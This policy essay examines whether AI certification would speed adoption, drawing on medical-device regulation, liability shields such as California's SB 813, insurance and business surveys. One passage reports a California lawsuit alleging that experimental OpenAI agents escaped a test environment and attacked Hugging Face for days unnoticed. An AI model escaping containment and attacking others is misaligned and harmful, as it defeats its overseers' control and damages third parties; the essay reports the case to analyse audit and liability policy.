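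Firms short of money were 25 to 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. This might have been true anyway, because developing a new kind of device is expensive, but a longer wait for approval makes pioneering even harder for a company with no other income. By contrast, FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern as saying that early entrants in drug markets have an advantage. Drugs are more alike than devices, and regulators have had decades to settle how to test them.

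Stern's evidence suggests that the delay arose more because the FDA was unsure how to judge the studies it received, and applicants were unsure what to send, than because the technology was unfamiliar. After the FDA published guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants got approval about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, faster. Part of the barrier to entry therefore came from vague requirements, which a regulator can clarify without lowering the standard.

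AI certifiers would face the same problem with each new kind of system. The first developer to seek a certificate for, say, an agent that negotiates contracts would have to work out with the certifier what counts as a pass. Its competitors could then copy the successful application. A small developer would therefore do better to wait, and if every developer waits, new kinds of system will be certified late.

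### When the FDA relaxed its rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a more lightly regulated category. Class III approval costs a firm about $75 million on average, according to an industry survey he cites. Makers of Class II devices, which carry moderate risk, usually need only show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That costs about $24 million and delays a product by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities.

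Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. He compared changes in these types with changes in similar types that the FDA did not reclassify. He left out moves from Class III that manufacturers had petitioned for, since they might have petitioned because they already had new products planned. Before the FDA acted, innovation and entry had followed similar trends in the two groups.

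| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | at least 140% more | 62% more (not significant in the main comparison) |
| New firms | 600% more | 72% more |
| Prices of related medical procedures | no clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | no clear change, but hospitalisations may have risen | hospitalisations 61–71% lower |

The 600 per cent rise in new firms is large partly because it starts from a small base. Each device type attracted about one entirely new firm every ten years before the change and about seven afterwards. Rogers also measured entry by FDA applications in one column and by patents in the other, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

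The pattern across firms is consistent with approval having been a barrier to entry. After the moves from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA procedures submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, compared with about 50 per cent more for the most experienced. The smallest firms also had the largest increases in patents. Rogers checked whether 20 new makers of spinal implants were subsidiaries of large companies, and found that only one was.

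The price results are less certain. Using claims from a single university health system, an earlier version of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) reported that procedure prices fell 40 per cent after devices moved from Class III to Class II. That fall does not appear in the 2025 version, which uses national insurance claims, but only 3 of the 12 device types could be matched to procedures in that data. The 32 per cent fall after moves from Class II to Class I covers 15 device types and is better supported, although it shrinks by about half when human coders, rather than a language model, match devices to procedures.

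Rogers mainly measured innovation and entry, so the study provides less evidence about how many patients used the devices. Rogers mentions in the 2023 version that deregulation increased use, and lower prices would tend to have that effect. For ventilator tubing, whose risks everyone understood, removing the review probably reduced trust only a little and let cheaper suppliers enter the market.

Most surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA removed the Class II review. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits, because clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court that they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot escape damages by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not detectably change. If Rogers's explanation is right, the same result should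 not be expected in a country where injured people rarely sue.

Applying the result to the most dangerous products would also be a mistake. Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of harm. That is only a correlation. But Rogers also found that relaxing the rules was riskier for newer types of device. He estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stopped making patients less safe once the type had existed for about 30 years, and moving one from Class II to Class I did so after about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, especially the first, because few device types moved out of Class III. The pattern makes sense, since engineers need time to learn how a product fails before anyone can write a simple standard for it.

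### Queues at the notified bodies

The EU has since moved towards the American approach. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires more clinical evidence and made notified bodies apply for authorisation again. Makers of existing devices also needed new certificates, so a small number of notified bodies received a large number of applications at about the same time. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for these older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because notified bodies could not process the applications in time.

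A shortage of certifiers can delay products long after the initial rush of applications. Suppose notified bodies can process 1,000 applications a year and receive 1,500. After two years, 1,000 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits a year for its review to begin. If applications then fall to 1,000 a year, the backlog stops growing, but the wait remains a year and will shorten only when notified bodies can process more applications than they receive.

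Grennan and Town's argument for longer trials does not support delays of this kind, because 16 months in a queue produces none of the evidence that doctors would get from a 16-month trial. Two schemes could therefore delay products equally and have opposite effects on adoption.

Evidence on how the new European rules have affected innovation is still thin. Until recently, it came largely from manufacturers' own accounts, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review. The review describes a new economic model of one way that delay does damage. A patent runs from the date of filing, so each extra month of assessment means one less month of protected sales. In the model, three more years of protection for makers of Class III devices would raise development work aimed at the EU by about 13 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions and does not measure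 how much innovation the delays have prevented.

Medical software, which includes many AI products, falls under the same regulation. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* lists lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups, and acquiring that expertise as an added cost. Manufacturers also need new skills to monitor products after sale, so the monitoring that Grennan and Town treated as free in their most favourable case costs money. The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies for some high-risk systems and could face the same shortage.

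### How well the comparison fits AI

Stern's figures imply that a pioneering device had the market to itself for roughly three to four years, so a seven-month delay hurt its manufacturer but was bearable. The same delay would erase the entire lead of an AI model that was six months ahead of its competitors. Developers may also change the model behind a chatbot every few months, whereas an implanted stent stays the same, so after a 16-month trial the certificate might describe a model that nobody still used.

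AI tests can be much faster than clinical trials. The extra time in American stent trials came mostly from recruiting patients, while an evaluator can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in a day and repeat them after each update. This works when the evaluator can judge the answers immediately. But finding out whether the people a hiring tool selects turn out to be good employees takes as long as it would without AI.

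General-purpose systems are also harder to test because the same language model might draft contracts, answer medical questions and write software, and a good result on one task is limited evidence about the others. Grennan and Town, by contrast, could treat a stent's quality as a single number because every stent does roughly the same job. In their model, extra trials were worth almost nothing when each month produced only a fifth as much information. An evaluator who split a fixed amount of testing across five unrelated uses could get about that little information on each. This favours certifying particular applications, at least where buyers mainly want to know whether the system will do their job well.

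Monitoring after sale looks more promising for AI than it was for stents, because developers can record how people use their systems and correct a fault for everyone at once. But conversation logs do not show whether a patient followed bad advice, just as hospital purchase records did not show whether a stent later failed. Developers would have to find out what happened to users and share the results with outsiders, which they have obvious reasons not to do.

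Most AI systems are also far too young for light regulation by Rogers's measure. Language models that carry out long tasks on their own have existed for only a few years, and people are still discovering how they fail. If AI resembles medical devices in this respect, testing is most informative in the same years that it delays the most innovation.

The device studies are least useful for judging harm to people who neither buy nor use the product. A failed stent injures the patient who received it, and the doctor who chose it has good reason to care. Grennan and Town valued testing by its effect on doctors' choices, so by their method a test for harms that buyers ignore would have no value. Rogers counted injuries from reports that identify the device involved, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never learn that the attacker used AI, or which model.

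## Certification as legal protection, and the role of insurers

A certificate that protects its holder in court could speed adoption by making firms less afraid of lawsuits. But that fear is also one of the main reasons firms take care, so the protection can make systems less safe.

### Four kinds of legal weight

Suppose a certified AI system is driving a delivery van when it injures a pedestrian, who sues the developer for carelessness. The certificate could affect the case in four ways.

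| Legal effect | What happens in court |
|---|---|
| None | The court ignores the certificate. |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The developer shows the certificate, and the court weighs it with everything else. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer was careful unless there is evidence that it was not. |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim, even if the developer was careless. |

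The best-known example of immunity is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A Medtronic heart catheter had ruptured inside Charles Riegel's artery in 1996, and he and his wife sued under New York law. The Court ruled against them because the FDA had already approved the catheter as a Class III device. Congress had barred states from adding to the federal requirements, and a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have done so.

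Medtronic gained its immunity after a demanding review by the FDA, which spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind. Afterwards, the manufacturer needed permission for any change that affected safety and had to report deaths and serious injuries. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

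In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to devices that the FDA cleared only as substantially equivalent to older ones. The FDA cleared 3,148 devices that way in 2005 and fully approved 32, so about 1 per cent of them earned immunity. Rogers thought injuries fell after some manufacturers lost the legal defence that the lighter clearance had given them. That defence must have been weaker than Medtronic's, so if he is right, even modest protection can make firms less careful.

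American states that regulate AI have mostly rewarded firms for following a recognised framework, without requiring a certificate. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that Utah added a safe harbour of this kind in 2025. According to LexBlog, Colorado's original AI Act had one too, but the state repealed the act in May 2026. Its replacement is due to take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops both the legal defences and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so firms have less to defend themselves against. Texas limited liability differently, by requiring proof of intent in discrimination claims.

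A company can follow a framework without an outside check. Safe harbours like Utah's may still increase demand for certificates, because a certificate is a convenient way to prove in court that a company followed the framework.

### The shield that California removed

California considered going much further in SB 813. Under the first version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued for personal injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that the system was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional.

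The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, called this protection "near total immunity" and noted that it also covered companies using the system. In one of its examples, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts it on the road anyway, and a car running it kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. According to the analysis, companies would have a reason not to look for dangers in certified systems, because knowing about them might make any harm look intentional.

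The certifiers would also have faced much less scrutiny than this immunity seemed to warrant. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have modified a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. According to the committee's analysis, certifiers were likely to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

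The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported it, arguing that it would "ensure widespread adoption based on trust and legal and regulatory clarity". Its opponents had very different complaints:

- The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account, and that injured people should not lose their rights if a certifier's standards were poor.
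- A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups argued that developers would cut corners if they were liable only for intentional harm.
- The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and objected to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.
- TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on existing standards organisations such as ISO.

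The consumer attorneys' argument is strong. A certificate that reflects real care should help a developer in court without any special rule, so immunity changes the verdict mainly when the developer was careless. But the attorneys overlook the cost and uncertainty of a trial, which careful developers also face.

At the April hearing, the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care that protected only developers. The change removed the protection for companies that use AI, even though their fear of lawsuits most directly slows adoption.

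Later versions also dropped the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from January, does not mention it in its summary of the bill, and quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". By July, several AI safety groups supported the bill while technology trade associations still opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

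The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore treat the audit as evidence, which is roughly what the consumer attorneys had said courts could do anyway. Failing to meet one of the scheme's standards does not by itself make a company liable.

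### How protection can remove a precaution

A numerical example shows what legislators risk when they grant a shield. Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 200 million to other people, and a precaution costing 4 million a year would reduce that chance to 1 per cent. The precaution would cut the average yearly loss from 10 million to 2 million, a saving of 8 million, so it is well worth taking.

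A developer that must pay for all the harm has a financial reason to take the precaution. But if a certificate cuts the damages by three quarters, the developer would pay only 50 million after an accident. The precaution would then save it 2 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would not take it. A rebuttable presumption could have the same effect if three out of four victims who would otherwise have won their cases lost because of it.

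| Developer's liability | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 million | 6 million | Yes |
| Cut by three quarters | 2.5 million | 4.5 million | No |
| None | 0 | 4 million | No |

In this example, the certificate can cut damages by up to half before the developer drops the precaution.

The developer would take the precaution if the certifier required it and checked for it. Its costs would then be 4.5 million a year with the certificate and 6 million without it, so it would be willing to pay up to 1.5 million a year for certification. On average, victims would otherwise have received the 1.5 million it saves.

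Certification encourages developers to take the precaution only if the certifier is reasonably good at checking. Suppose a developer that skips the precaution and gets caught loses its certificate and faces full liability for the year. Skipping then costs it 10 million if the certifier notices and 2.5 million otherwise. Complying costs 4.5 million, so skipping is more expensive on average only if the certifier notices more than about 27 per cent of the time. If the certificate gives complete immunity, the certifier has to notice more than 40 per cent of the time. Stronger legal protection therefore requires a more reliable certifier, and the first version of SB 813 offered very strong protection with few checks on the certifiers.

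Full liability can also fail to make firms take precautions, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up with assets of 60 million loses at most 60 million in an accident, so the precaution saves it only 2.4 million a year. In this example, any firm with assets below 100 million would skip the precaution even without a legal shield.

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

The strongest argument for legal protection is that uncertain liability can deter useful products as well as dangerous ones. Suppose an AI tool would save a hospital 3 million a year and cause 1 million in harm, so the hospital should use it. If the hospital expects courts to blame the tool for bad outcomes it did not cause, and to award damages averaging 5 million a year, it will not use the tool. A safe harbour for certified tools could lead the hospital to adopt it.

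Courts may also treat new products unfairly. Supporters of Riegel argue that juries lack the FDA's expertise in weighing a device's benefits against its risks. Kip Viscusi found experimentally in 1999 that judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) documents a case where liability deterred innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits over breast implants around the same time. Large suppliers of polymers and silicone earned little from medical implants, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

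Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the loss of materials caused the decline, not a fall in demand for implants. The polymer suppliers' own innovation did not decline.

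In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered about four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices had cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not weigh this against any gains in safety. They suggest something similar could happen in AI, where large suppliers may serve many small firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

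The comparison supports narrower protection than SB 813 first offered. Congress protected companies that had no control over an implant's design, but left the implant's maker liable. A language model's developer has much more influence over how a chatbot behaves than DuPont had over a jaw implant. The developer might reasonably be protected when a customer misuses its model, but the comparison is a poor argument for protecting it from liability for its own mistakes.

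Other evidence suggests that liability does less damage to innovation and sometimes encourages it. Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, probably because doctors had less reason to want safer devices.

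*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines major lawsuits against 45 leading medical-device firms between 1995 and 2020. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While a lawsuit was active, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new product in the same category, and other firms in that category cut back about half as much. The slowdown did not spread to other categories, patenting continued, and new products returned to their earlier rate about two years after the lawsuit ended.

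The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer, since a smaller share of the problems reported with them were deaths or injuries. However, Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the rate of harm. One reason for the delay is that a firm that improves its design during a lawsuit may help the other side show that the original was defective. An AI developer facing a lawsuit might postpone a safety fix for the same reason.

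Both of their papers measure innovation, not how many more people would use a product if its maker had legal protection. Such protection could raise or lower adoption, because the people who may be harmed are often also customers. In the earlier example of a market for AI systems, a buyer lost 40 from an unsound system. If the supplier had to compensate that loss in full, the buyer could safely buy without a certificate. Liability then works like a warranty, and legal protection that removed it would give careful buyers a new reason not to buy.

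A government can also reduce uncertainty without reducing damages. Stern found that approvals of new devices sped up once the FDA explained what it wanted to see. Similarly, an AI standard that clearly described what a careful hospital should do would help hospitals predict what a court would expect, and careless hospitals would remain liable.

### Whether courts can replace checks in advance

Supporters of immunity see approval as a substitute for liability, because once an expert body has judged a product safe enough, a court would be repeating that work with less expertise. Opponents see approval as a minimum standard, partly because the FDA depends on manufacturers for information that sometimes comes out only during a lawsuit.

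Economists have good reasons to think that liability and safety regulation can complement each other. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability fails when a firm cannot pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued, while a regulator often knows less than the firm about its particular risks. In 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson modelled firms that are unsure how much care a court will demand. Some of these firms take too little care, which a minimum standard checked in advance can correct. That standard can be lower than it would have to be without liability.

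The start-up with 60 million in assets would skip the precaution under liability alone, but would have to take it if a certificate were compulsory and the certifier required it. A large developer would take the precaution anyway. It might also know of precautions that the certifier had never considered, and liability gives it a reason to take those too.

Evidence from medical devices supports both views. Galasso and Luo found that after the Riegel decision, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices that had only lighter clearance. Approval had therefore partly replaced liability, as the law intended.

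But they also found that lawsuits depended on information collected by the regulator. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device file millions of problem reports in a database that the public could not see. More public reports led to more lawsuits, but additional hidden reports did not. Liability may therefore work less well if AI certifiers keep their findings secret.

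### What insurers could add

Insurance can make a firm willing to use AI by covering a loss it could not bear alone. It can also reward precautions if the insurer can observe them. In the example with the 200 million loss, an insurer covering all of it expects to pay 10 million a year without the precaution and 2 million with it. The insurer can therefore offer a discount of up to 8 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If it cannot tell which developers have taken the precaution, it has to charge them all the same premium, and a developer saves nothing by taking it. A certificate could show the insurer which developers have done so.

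Insurers are in one respect better judges of certificates than ordinary buyers, because an insurer that gave large discounts for lax certificates would have to pay for the accidents. After enough claims, it would also know whether certified systems fail less often.

When insurers cannot estimate a risk, they may refuse to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from 2026 to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A firm whose policy has such a clause may delay using AI or pay for separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, offers cover linked to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Such cover could speed adoption among firms that would not use AI uninsured, but there seems to be no public evidence of how many such firms exist.

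Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* gives several reasons why few firms pay for independent assurance. Demand comes mainly from regulation, liability or market expectations. Many organisations do not appreciate the risks of AI or the benefits of assurance, and the quality of assurers still has to improve. Assurers also struggle to get access to the systems and documents they need. If liability is a main source of demand, a law that reduced liability without requiring a certificate in return would weaken the market for certification.

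Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, expects insurers to increase demand for assurance eventually, but calls insurance "not a ready-made lever". Insurers need reliable assessments before they can price the risk, while assurers are waiting for customers such as insurers to pay for better assessments.

It also predicts that insurance will mainly cover legal liability, which limits the risks that insurers will check. If a law makes certified developers immune from liability, insurers have little to cover and little reason to question the certificate. The same is true of harm that nobody can trace to a developer.

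Policy limits also weaken insurers' incentive to reward precautions against very large losses. If a policy pays at most 50 million towards the 200 million loss, the precaution saves the insurer only 2 million a year, so the insurer will not offer a discount large enough to cover the precaution's cost. A developer with enough money to pay the remaining loss still has reason to prevent it, but one that would go bankrupt does not. Insurers are therefore likely to be more useful for frequent, moderate accidents than for catastrophes.

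### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over harm to people who were not party to any sale. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it controlled such tests.

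A certificate for OpenAI's released products would have been of little relevance to the case, because the models involved were experimental. A certificate for the company's procedures might nominally have covered testing, but the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. An examiner could have found the problem beforehand only by testing whether agents could escape and whether anyone would notice. This supports Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should examine the whole developer, including what it does before release.

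Even the immunity in the first version of SB 813 would probably not have stopped the state's lawsuit. It applied to claims for personal injury and property damage, while the state is suing over a public nuisance and unfair business practices. It might have blocked a property damage claim by Hugging Face, but only if a certifier had approved the experimental models.

Under the enacted law, an audit would count as evidence, although California has until January 2028 to set up the scheme. If an auditor had tested OpenAI's containment and found it sound, the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care. But if OpenAI had ignored an auditor's warning about weaknesses, the state could use the report against the company. A developer that foresees this might ask its auditor to examine something else, unless the certifier decides what to test.

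A certificate could also have made OpenAI's position worse. If the company had advertised one that wrongly described its tests as secure, the state could have cited it as another misleading statement.

OpenAI's customers had little reason to demand a test of the containment, because the agents attacked another company. If California wins, the penalties could give OpenAI and its competitors a financial reason to commission such tests themselves.

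## Surveys and market records on AI itself

The evidence about AI itself comes mostly from surveys. They suggest that safety worries hold some firms back, but that many others see no use for AI or lack the skills to use it. They also show that AI has spread quickly without any general certification, mostly in work where a person can check the result.

### What people say about certified AI

One of the largest surveys of public attitudes to AI, by the audit firm KPMG (2025) and the University of Melbourne, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Researchers asked people whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system under each of eight conditions. For assurance by an independent third party, 74 per cent agreed, the lowest score of the eight. The other seven, which included monitoring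 of the system's accuracy and training for the staff who use it, scored between 82 and 86 per cent. KPMG's headline figure of 83 per cent covers all eight conditions, so it overstates support for outside assurance.

Agreeing with such a sentence requires no action, and people agreed with nearly everything on the list. Someone can also become more willing to trust a system without trusting it enough to use it. Many of those who agreed already use AI. Suppose 60 people in 100 use it, and 74 per cent of both users and non-users agree. Only about 30 of those who agree are then non-users, and if one in ten of them started using AI, use would rise from 60 people to 63. The 74 per cent figure is compatible with that increase and with no increase at all.

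KPMG also modelled what predicts acceptance of AI, meaning approval of its use in society. The strongest predictor combined confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI with a belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. Its total association with acceptance, direct plus indirect through trust, was 0.44 (0.17 + 0.62 × 0.43), compared with 0.32 for expected benefits and −0.08 for worry about risks.

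Advocates of certification could find some support in the 0.44, but the −0.08 suggests that fear of harm has little to do with whether people accept AI. People were also probably not judging actual safeguards. In the same survey, 83 per cent were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their own country, yet 43 per cent thought the safeguards adequate. Their answers may mostly reflect a general trust in governments and companies, which a certificate would not necessarily create. People who like using AI may also assume that it must be adequately regulated.

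### What holds firms back

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, an official survey, asked firms about obstacles more directly. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 British businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They asked firms that did not use AI, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?", and asked users what had prevented them in the past. The most common answer, from 71 per cent, was that the firm had not identified a use for AI. Limited skills came next at 60 per cent, while 28 per cent cited unclear regulation, 23 per cent cost and 22 per cent ethical concerns.

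Twenty-two per cent of firms cited ethical concerns as a barrier, and 80 per cent of those firms rated them as significant, which is about 18 per cent of all firms. By the same calculation, the lack of an identified use was a significant barrier for about 44 per cent of firms, and limited skills for 36 per cent. DSIT nevertheless describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, because of the 80 per cent figure among firms that cited them. In follow-up interviews, some of the ethical concerns were about job losses, which no safety certificate would address. An architecture practice asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design, a worry that certification might ease.

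The US Census Bureau asks businesses that do not plan to use AI in the next six months why not. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports the answers from that state, where AI use closely tracks the national average. About 63 per cent of these businesses said AI was not applicable to them, and 22 per cent cited privacy or security.

According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56 per cent of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI. The 22 per cent of these that were worried about privacy or security amount to about 12 per cent of all businesses, while about 19 per cent were already using AI. If certification persuaded every worried firm to adopt AI, use would rise by more than half. The real gain would be much smaller, since firms could give several reasons for having no plans, and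 some of the worried ones presumably had no use for AI either.

Safety and legal worries rank higher in other surveys. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, uses a survey of about 6,000 firms to report why some used AI little or not at all. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked firms that had considered AI why they decided against it. BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, has published those results for 2025. YouGov asked small British businesses that already use software to name their top barriers to adopting AI.

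| Source and firms asked | No use for AI | Lack of skills or knowledge | Privacy, ethics or reliability | Law or regulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT: British firms with 5 or more staff | 71% | 60% | 22% (ethics) | 28% | 23% |
| Smith: North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | 63% | 22% (knowledge) | 22% (privacy or security) | – | 7% |
| Ferrando and colleagues: euro-area firms without heavy AI use | 16% | 25% | 19% (data, privacy or ethics), 13% (distrust of results) | – | 9% |
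| BCCI: EU firms that had considered AI | 18% | 70% | 53% (data protection) | 54% | – |
| YouGov: small British firms that use software | – | – | 65% (reliability), 51% (security or privacy) | 33% | – |

The surveys worded their questions differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Part of the pattern still makes sense, because firms that have looked into buying an AI system have found things to worry about, while those that have never thought seriously about AI say they have no use for it. The same pattern appears within single surveys. Among the British firms that planned to adopt AI, 43 per cent cited unclear regulation, compared with 28 per cent of all firms. In the euro area, technology and research firms had the largest share of heavy users, but they were also the most likely of any sector to cite concerns about data, privacy or ethics (26 per cent) and to distrust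 AI's results (23 per cent).

These results are the strongest survey evidence for the claim that certification speeds adoption, since a certificate is most likely to sway a firm that is already considering a purchase. But lack of expertise was the most common obstacle among the EU firms that had considered AI. A certificate for a company's procedures would also do little to reassure the small British firms worried about reliability, because it does not measure how often a product is wrong. It would remove legal uncertainty only if courts or regulators gave it some weight.

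*Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data showing that nearly half of workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. A certificate might ease privacy concerns if employees knew about it, but not objections to AI in principle.

Firms' stated reasons are an uncertain guide to what would change their behaviour, but researchers can test possible influences by running an experiment inside a survey. In the euro-area survey, they told some randomly chosen firms about their domestic competitors' investment in AI. Most firms had underestimated how many competitors were investing, and those given the information raised their own planned rate of AI investment by nearly two percentage points. Researchers could use the same method to show some firms a certificate for a product they might buy. This would still measure plans, but those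 of real business customers, whom the experiments with seals left out.

### How far AI has spread without general certification

The U.S. Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent did from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the figure had reached 25 per cent by December 2026. Only about one business in ten answers the survey, so the true figure could differ somewhat if AI users are more or less willing to reply than other businesses.

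AI use is more common among employees than among firms. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. The gap arises partly because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Some employees also use chatbots that their employer never formally adopted.

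In Britain, AI use among firms with ten or more staff rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to 35 per cent in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. Forty-one per cent said that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months.

No general rule required a certificate for these uses, so certification is evidently not necessary for AI to spread, but it could still have an effect. Some suppliers of popular AI tools hold SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates, and some of their customers may have insisted on them. The figures also include no comparison group, so the possibility that AI would have spread faster with better certificates can't be ruled out.

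The figures provide even less evidence about high-stakes uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms with AI most often used it for sales and marketing (52 per cent), business strategy (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Where employees used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing, searching for information and analysing documents. An employee can read a draft email before sending it, and a bad one does limited damage. In DSIT's survey, 84 per cent of the firms using AI said that people checked its output at least to some extent.

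Certification partly substitutes for this kind of checking. It should matter most where users cannot easily tell a good answer from a bad one, or where a mistake does serious harm before anyone notices. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make checking harder, but only 7 per cent of the British firms using AI had them in early 2025. The easy spread of chatbots is therefore weak evidence of how readily hospitals would adopt an uncertified system to choose drug doses.

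Industry-wide figures don't show whether a lack of assurance holds back high-stakes uses of AI. Gallup found that 29 per cent of finance employees used AI daily, second only to technology, even though finance is heavily regulated. But a bank employee who summarises meetings with a chatbot counts as a user, as does one who relies on AI to decide who gets a loan. Researchers would have to ask about particular decisions, and about systems that firms tested and then rejected.

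### The certificates on sale

ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate for management procedures, has the most official backing. UKAS reported around September 2025 that seven certifiers had nearly completed accreditation for it and that 12 more had applications in progress. As part of the process, UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. These figures cover firms that want to sell the certificate and don't measure how many customers hold it.

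A newer product comes closer to testing what an AI system does. The AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, and the insurance start-up behind AIUC-1 have announced a joint offering (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An auditor examines a company's controls for SOC 2, and AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. This suits AI better than a single examination, but a developer that updates its agent every month would still release about two untested versions for each tested one.

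Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and is one of the seven certifiers on UKAS's list. She writes that buyers' decisions depend on who assessed a system and what the assessment covered and left out. She has a commercial interest in this claim, and she supports it by explaining what a careful executive would need to know, not with sales records. She also accepts two familiar criticisms, that customers may read too much into a narrow assessment and that small developers may be unable to afford one.

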